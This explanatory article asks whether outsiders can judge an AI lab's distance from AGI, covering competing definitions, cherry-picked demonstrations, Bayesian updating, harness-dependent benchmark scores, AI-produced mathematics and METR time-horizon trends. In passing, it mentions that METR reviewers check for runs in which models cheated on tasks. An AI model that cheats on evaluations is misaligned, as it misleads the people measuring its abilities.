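# Can outsiders tell how close an AI lab is to AGI, and could they stop it?

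## What does "close to AGI" mean, and who counts as an outsider?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, rather than just one, such as chess. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. Several large AI companies now say they aim to build AGI, and they do most of that work out of public view. Governments, rival states and ordinary citizens have reason to want to know how close these companies are, because AGI could displace many workers or shift the military balance. They have to judge from outside, and their answer depends on what they can see and what they mean by "AGI" and "close".

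### How a lab makes a model, and when others see it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Building one starts with pretraining, in which engineers run a vast amount of text, code and images through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

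Further training makes the raw predictor useful. Staff supply examples of good answers, reward outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks, and train the model on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. The finished model's performance still depends on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time people use to bring out an ability. The same model may fail a task in a single chat reply but complete it when given a code interpreter and fifty attempts.

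Employees usually then use the model internally for a period, testing it, writing software with it and possibly using it to help build its successor. The company then releases it, typically as a paid service, along with a document of test results that the company has selected. The public version may have safeguards that block some uses, and some models are never released. Real projects are less orderly than this sequence, since a lab keeps many intermediate versions and users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities long after its launch.

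Outsiders normally get access to a model only at release. Before that, they may notice a new data centre or hear what the company chooses to tell them, but they can't query the model unless the lab invites them to. This matters because the "arrival" of AGI can refer to several events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes three. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into products and workflows. Later, it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between these events can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn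 against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. Still, if outsiders wait for a change in economic statistics, the event that matters for safety may already have happened.

Transformative AI is a related term, defined by the AI's effects. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system has transformative capability if it could change the economy, research or the balance of power on a large scale, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. A model could have this capability while it is still only on a lab's own servers.

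### Three definitions of AGI

Early notions of AGI included physical work, such as making coffee or fixing a car. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how, as robotics lagged, the field narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Definitions still differ considerably.

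Google DeepMind defines AGI on a scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance (how well it does a task, compared with adults who have the relevant skill) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). A general system is "Emerging" if it does as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. It is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. A superintelligence, the highest level, outperforms everyone. The system must be able to learn new tasks, but it doesn't need physical skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, although those systems already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. Competent AGI is the closest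 to what people usually mean by AGI. A system's level depends on what it can demonstrably do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

Morris and colleagues deliberately list no tasks and set no pass mark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, notes that the choice of benchmarks, the certification and any later revision all remain linked to the lab that wrote the framework.

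OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans or how much work counts as "most". Morris and colleagues think this threshold best fits their Exceptional level, two steps above Competent.

The most exacting wording of the three appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. For the panel, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times what the human labour would cost. (Even this is not quite settled: a footnote in the same publication sets the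 bar at *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

| | Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | OpenAI, charter | Forecasting Research Institute, panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with | Median skilled adult | "Humans" | 90th-percentile professional |
| Breadth | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Most economically valuable work | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
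| Cost limit | None | None | Five times human labour |
| Must be on sale | No | Not stated | Yes |

A hypothetical system that outperforms 60% of skilled adults on nearly all cognitive tasks, but costs twenty times as much to run as a person costs to employ, would be Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale. Whether it would count under the charter depends on whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. It would fail the forecasting panel's definition on skill and price, and also on availability if the lab kept it in-house. If the price of computing then fell by three quarters, the system would pass the panel's cost test without becoming any more capable. The availability condition is a problem for anyone trying to watch a lab, because it means no internal model can count as AGI, however capable it is.

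When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that there was no result on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, the kind of evidence the charter's definition calls for. Four months earlier, before Astra was public, the median expert on the institute's panel had put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Brockman and the panel were also answering different questions, and most of the 24-year gap between them could come from wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which two descriptions of human-level automation produced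 median dates 69 years apart.

The definition of AGI used to have financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Their contract tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. Willison (2026) has collected the successive versions of the clause, including one under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The two companies amended the deal in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

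Some psychologists would reject the question. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, there is no single threshold for a lab to be close to. Her objection does not apply to transformative capability, though. A system could transform research or warfare without being general in any deep sense, and for many outsiders that is what is worth watching for.

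### Close in time, in capability, or in problems left to solve

Two people who agree on a definition of AGI can still mean different things by "close". OpenAI's charter is a rare case where the time frame is explicit. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Because such an estimate includes a probability and a deadline, later events can count for or against it.

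Closeness in capability means how far a current system is from the standard it has to meet. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and comparing the system's score on each with the distribution of human results. They show profiles only for hypothetical systems because several faculties still lack good tests, with large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Their human sample consists of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people skilled at the task. Both frameworks come from Google DeepMind, but "better than the median human" is a lower bar in Burnell's than in Morris's.

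A lab can be near AGI in capability but far from it in time, or the reverse, depending on how hard the remaining research problems are. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Dan Hendrycks and others that gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. If more computing power can fix the memory problem, the remaining progress might take a year, but if the fix needs an idea that nobody has had, the score can't be used to predict the date. Morris and colleagues expect that progress between levels of AGI may be uneven, and that a system which acquired the ability to learn new skills might climb the remaining levels quickly.

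### Who stands outside

An outsider is anyone without routine access to a lab's unreleased systems. That takes in people with very different views of the lab.

The general public sees demonstrations, announcements and published scores. Science News reports that many developers give only a single accuracy figure per benchmark, without showing which questions the model got wrong. Paying users can also test the model on their own problems, but they may not get its best performance. As evidence, Morris and colleagues cite user studies and marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts.

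Independent evaluators have expertise that most users lack. They include research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A lab may let them test a model before release, and they then see more than any customer does. However, the lab decides which version they get, for how long and with what tools.

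Domestic regulators should be even closer to the labs, since a legislature can give them the power to demand access, but in practice they have had less of that power than one might expect. The US government reviewed Astra before its launch, but Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes the process as voluntary. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) adds that the American framework expressly disclaims any power to clear models in advance, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

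Foreign intelligence services have no right of access. They might covertly learn things that no regulator has asked for, or they might learn nothing. They do not publish what they know, so their place at the far end of this range is partly a guess.

### Three inferences and two ways to be wrong

Any outsider who says how close a lab is has made three inferences, usually without separating them.

Outsiders have to infer what a system can do from what the lab has shown. At Astra's launch, OpenAI played a video in which the model turned a plain yellow circle into a 3D game within minutes, following spoken instructions. The clip might be the best of many takes, or it might understate what the model can do with better tools. Burnell and colleagues note that the intelligence people credit to a model depends on its harness, the software that manages its tools and memory, much as a person might seem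 cleverer with a calculator.

Another runs from that system to the lab's best one. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), an interview from the eve of Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive said far more capable models were coming soon and asked people to "take our word for it". Even someone who had tested Astra exhaustively would have had little other evidence about those models. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that labs can track how far they have automated their own research, while outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

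The last is the distance from the lab's best system to the threshold, which insiders also struggle to judge. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says the heads of AI companies have the best visibility into the next generation of models, but lists their unclear definition of AGI as a weakness. Full access to a lab would reveal its best system and greatly help outsiders find out what that system can do, but it would not show how far away AGI is.

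An observer with an independent 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps has only about a 51% chance of being right at all of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The final verdict may be right more often than that, because errors sometimes cancel. For example, an observer who underrates the lab's best system and also sets the threshold too low can be roughly right by luck.

An observer can raise a false alarm, by judging that a project is close to AGI when it is not, or miss a warning, by failing to notice that a project is close. Without better evidence, an observer can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. A government that acts on every striking demonstration will seldom miss a real breakthrough but will often disrupt ordinary work, while one that waits for proof may get it after the capability is in use. Which error is worse depends on the action being considered,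 because a mistaken request for information does much less harm than a mistaken threat against another state. Observers can count these errors only if they fix the definition of AGI and the deadline beforehand. Suppose a regulator had announced in August 2026 that OpenAI was within two years of AGI. The announcement would be right with nearly two years to spare on Brockman's view of Astra, but a false alarm by more than two decades on the median expert's date.

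## What can an informed outsider infer from a public demonstration?

An honest demonstration proves that a system did something at least once. OpenAI's video of the yellow circle shows that Astra can make a 3D game from spoken instructions. It doesn't show how often Astra succeeds, or several other things that matter for judging how advanced the lab is.

The number of attempts is often the largest unknown, because a lab can repeat a task until the model succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts and the lab records fifty. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The lab can then publish a clip that looks exactly like one from a model that succeeds every time, although the model will fail for 19 out of 20 customers who try the task once.

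The lab also picks the task, sometimes after seeing which ones went well. Its staff may have suggested the method, steered the model away from dead ends or tidied up the output. The result may also have taken so much computing time that the lab could not afford many more like it.

Occasionally a demonstration does not show even the one success it appears to show. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and drawings and talk about them in real time. Google then told Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and that a voice-over read out parts of those prompts. Gemini did produce the answers, but the video was not evidence that it could hold a spoken conversation about live video, because no such conversation had taken place.

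### How far one demonstration should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a viewer should learn from a demonstration:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the viewer's odds before the demonstration, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the demonstration if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

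Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a lab is within a year of AGI. The lab then shows its model running a small software project from start to finish. The viewer thinks a lab within a year of AGI would be 80% likely to give such a demonstration, and a lab further away 40% likely. The likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, and the viewer's estimate rises from 10% to about 18%.

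Now suppose the viewer remembers that labs show their best results. A lab that is years from AGI can try hundreds of projects and publish the one that worked, so the probability of seeing a success from such a lab might be 70% rather than 40%. Although the demonstration is the same, the ratio falls to 80/70, or about 1.14, and the viewer's belief reaches only about 11%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real lab, so the rule won't settle an argument about how close OpenAI is to AGI. It is useful because applying it makes viewers consider how easily a lab far from AGI could have produced the same demonstration, which they tend to forget when a video is impressive. If only 4% of such labs could have produced it, the ratio would be 20 and the viewer's estimate of the probability that the lab is close would rise to 69%.

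Repeated demonstrations are also easy to overcount. Three independent demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by eight and raise a probability of 10% to 47%. But three clips of one model that a company chose for a single launch aren't independent, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Two scores for the same model on the same day

A lab loses some of its freedom to choose what to show when an outside body designs and runs the test. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the new model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

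The difference comes from the harness. In the foundation's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation grows long.

Astra scored 62.7% with the notepad at its maximum reasoning effort, for about $26,000. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at a slightly lower effort setting, for about $19,000. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's best result in the Standard harness.

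The two organisations had already argued about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each provider's special settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. It now reports scores both with and without those settings.

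The figures that spread at Astra's launch, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, came from different harnesses, so many readers never saw a like-for-like comparison. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage set the two figures side by side. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The mismatched figures therefore exaggerated the improvement, but it was still eightfold.

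The Standard score is better for comparing models over time, but the adapter score is more relevant to judging what the lab can do, since OpenAI's engineers are free to use their own software. Neither is the model's "true" score, so a viewer who hears only one number needs to know which harness produced it.

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to learn a new game, even once it could solve one. But in the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That unexpected result is harder to dismiss as evidence that AGI is close than a clip the lab picked for itself. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. However, before any model came near a full score, ARC Prize had said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that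 Astra's result does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work people do.

### Counting the failures

Mathematics has become the labs' favourite subject for demonstrations, partly because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the lab chose it. Its weakness as evidence is that labs don't report their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it called "a selection" of results from an unreleased version of Astra. Willison noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solved problem but gave no figure for the problems it tried and failed to solve.

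Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark to supply such figures, using problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed many hundreds of problems, and several of the first open problems that AI solved were his. His problems range from neglected puzzles to questions central to whole subfields, so "AI solves Erdős problem" may be minor or major news. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the catalogue of these problems, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered both hard and significant. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that one-off successes "fall short of a systematic study".

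Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch ran five models: a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Over all attempts it solved five problems at least once:

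| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A company advertising Astra could truthfully announce that Astra had settled problem 548 for $363. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and included 172 failed attempts on other problems. The table also shows that Astra can settle problem 74 whenever someone asks but may have settled problems 548 and 571 by luck, a difference that would not be visible in a press release.

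Epoch's 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because turning an argument into Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page written proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model could find the key idea for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

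The figure also applies only to the models that Epoch could test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them with a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training that model on 28 August. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company said it had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they had no proofs to check. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

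This release gave outsiders much more of the information they need. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The company told reporters that most results each came from one agent answering one prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

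Some of the best-known results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure, and people edited the zeta paper to make it readable (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). A reader who knew only the release's most famous theorems would therefore get a wrong idea of how the model typically worked.

The manuscripts have been checked unevenly. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many proofs, which anyone can run, and warned that some of the others might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a sign error, which broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses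 and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 papers are about 2% of the 722 released, but the share with mistakes could well be higher, since few mathematicians can have read much of the release.

OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish the results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. Outsiders could easily mistake the consultation for approval of the proofs.

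Even with some errors, hundreds of results from about 4,000 problems are hard to explain by luck. The ratio of 372 groups to 4,000 problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because a group can cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it judged too minor. If OpenAI's count is honest, the company did not try a million problems and show only the few that worked. Outsiders can't yet check the count or the claim about single prompts, because they have neither the model nor the prompts.

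The results are much stronger evidence about mathematics than about AGI. Labs can train models on problems with checkable solutions, and proofs are an extreme example. A lab might therefore reach this level in mathematics while its models remained mediocre at running a company or caring for a patient. A viewer needs to know how often that would happen to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and nobody has a good estimate.

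### A proof that outsiders checked in a day

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. The conjecture governs how evenly prime numbers are spread, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved it. He posted 17 million lines of Lean code with the note.

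Checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did it. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of his code was exactly the one in Mathlib, which guards against proving something that only resembles the hypothesis. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages checked the export. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran the proof on his own computer, and told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old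 Riemann hypothesis*, that he had seen at least three other successful checks.

Few claims by anyone at an AI lab have been examined so thoroughly by outsiders, but the examination covered only the theorem, not Claude's share of the work. For that, outsiders depend on Alpöge, an employee of the company that makes Claude. He says he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a chain of transformations to replace a step that fails for whole numbers. By his account, Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied. His account is believable, partly because it is unflattering to him, but no proof checker can test it.

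Other reported details were less reliable than the theorem. Several outlets reported that the written-out argument filled more than 250,000 pages. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure. It also identifies the model as an internal version of Claude, which his announcement had not done.

An outsider who had followed Claude's earlier work would not have expected the proof. In August Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it produced a lesser result about the zeta function. It had tried 650 ideas that failed, and the people overseeing it did little more than encourage it, according to the company's account in Scientific American. The same article quotes James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, who saw "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the hypothesis. He may have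 been right about those approaches, but a different one succeeded three months later. An expert who can explain precisely why a demonstrated method will not reach a goal may still be poor at predicting when a lab will reach it.

### Who gets the credit

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, and the main dispute can become how much of the work was done by people and how much by the model. Suppose an AI lab announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university group replies that it had studied the system for years and had shared its findings with the model.

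The enzyme system could be real and new to the scientific literature on either account, but the two accounts imply different things about the model's ability. Finding an unknown system in raw data would be a sign of independent scientific ability. Extending or confirming what specialists had told it would be useful, but much weaker models can also give that kind of help, so a lab far from AGI could easily have shown the same thing. An outsider who can't see the conversations can't tell which account is right, or how much of each is true.

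### What a lab's silence shows

Labs control when they announce results as well as what they show. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press report, Alpöge says he found his proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to list its shares on the stock market, and the note appeared five days later. OpenAI claimed more than 100 solved problems and published proofs 15 days later. A few weeks without an announcement are therefore very weak evidence that a lab has nothing to announce.

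Bayes' rule also applies to longer silences. In the earlier example, a lab within a year of AGI gave the demonstration 80% of the time and a more distant lab 40% of the time, so they stay silent 20% and 60% of the time. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers the viewer's belief that the lab is within a year of AGI from 10% to about 4%. But this assumes that a lab near AGI wants to show its progress. If it would rather hide its progress, and would give the demonstration only 30% of the time, the ratio becomes 70/60 and silence raises the viewer's belief from 10% to about 11.5%.

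The meaning of silence depends on the lab's motives. A start-up that needs investors has a strong reason to show its results, so a long silence from one is mildly reassuring. A military project, or a company that fears regulation or theft, may go quiet because it has succeeded. Silence is most informative when it follows a habit of publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but a lab may also stop publishing because its lawyers have become more cautious or its latest model performed worse than expected.

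### What to ask of a demonstration

The mathematicians who advised OpenAI urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing behind each result, and to avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI's October release came with estimates of the computing but neither the prompts nor the model's name. A viewer can put a slightly longer set of questions to any lab:

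- How many tasks did the lab try, and how many times did it try each one?
- Who chose the task, and did they choose it before seeing any results?
- Which model was it, in which harness, and do the scores beside it come from the same harness?
- What did people contribute? A full transcript is the best answer, and a summary written by the lab is a poor substitute.
- What did the whole effort cost, including the failures?
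- Who has checked the result without relying on the lab, and what exactly did they check? The answer for the Riemann proof is excellent on the mathematics and almost blank on Claude's role.
- Could the model have looked the answer up? Epoch cuts its test models off from the internet and gives them a library of papers that ends in 2022.
- Could a lab that was ten years from AGI have shown the same thing? If it easily could have, the viewer's estimate should barely move, however good the show was.

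## Do benchmark trends show how much distance remains?

A trend in test scores can show how fast models are improving, but it can show how far they are from AGI only if a point on the scale marks AGI. Nobody has agreed on such a point for either of the two most cited trends, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one number.

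### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the same tasks, with the same instructions, that it gives the models. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

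METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and β equal to 1, a model would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and about 9% of tasks that take a working month.

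At its 50% horizon, a model succeeds on about half of tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

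*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

### How Epoch combines many tests

No benchmark stays useful for long enough to track AI over many years. Older models score near zero on the hard tests, newer ones score near 100% on the easy tests, and few models have taken all of them. The ECI gets round this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time:

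expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch's software estimates the values that best fit all the known scores. This can put models that have never taken the same test on one scale, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

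Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140, another has a difficulty of 160, and *a* is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 150 would score 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. A model at 167 would score over 99% on the easier benchmark and 80% on the harder one. If the next model reached 177, its score on the easier benchmark would barely change, but its score on the harder one would rise to 97%. The index therefore depends on Epoch continuing to find harder benchmarks.

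In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, the highest at the time. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including Astra 6.2 and Gemini Neon (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*), so 167 may no longer be the highest score.

A score of 167 is of little use for judging the distance left, because the ECI has no human baseline and no score that represents AGI. It is better suited to measuring the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not find the same acceleration on a fourth measure, a machine-learning test that gives models no outside tools, though it had limited data for that test.

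### From two working days to a working month

Claude Mythos Preview has the highest time horizon on METR's 2026 task suite. METR tested it in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, but calls any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

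People often extend this trend to a working month, or about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes 3.4 doublings, since 167/16 is about 10.4, and 2 to the power of 3.4 is about the same. How long that takes depends on which stretch of history sets the pace. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave three doubling times:

| Data used | Doubling time | Time for 3.4 doublings | Date reached, counting from March 2026 |
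| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 |

The one-year spread comes entirely from the choice of starting point, and the choice of success rate matters just as much. Mythos has an 80% horizon of about four hours, so reaching a month at that success rate would take 5.4 doublings, or about 23 months at the middle doubling rate.

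Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models were moving through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the two faster rates in the table may overstate how quickly horizons will grow from here.

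If a model does reach 167 hours next year, it could complete half of the month-long tasks in a suite made up mostly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon a hundred times shorter in some other field would be 100 minutes.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success. A month of most people's work includes finding out what the client wants, persuading colleagues and noticing that the original plan was a mistake. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code, and someone who knows the project might finish much sooner.

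METR tried to test some of this in the November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, but they suggest that a model can have a long horizon in coding and still have poor judgement about what is worth doing.

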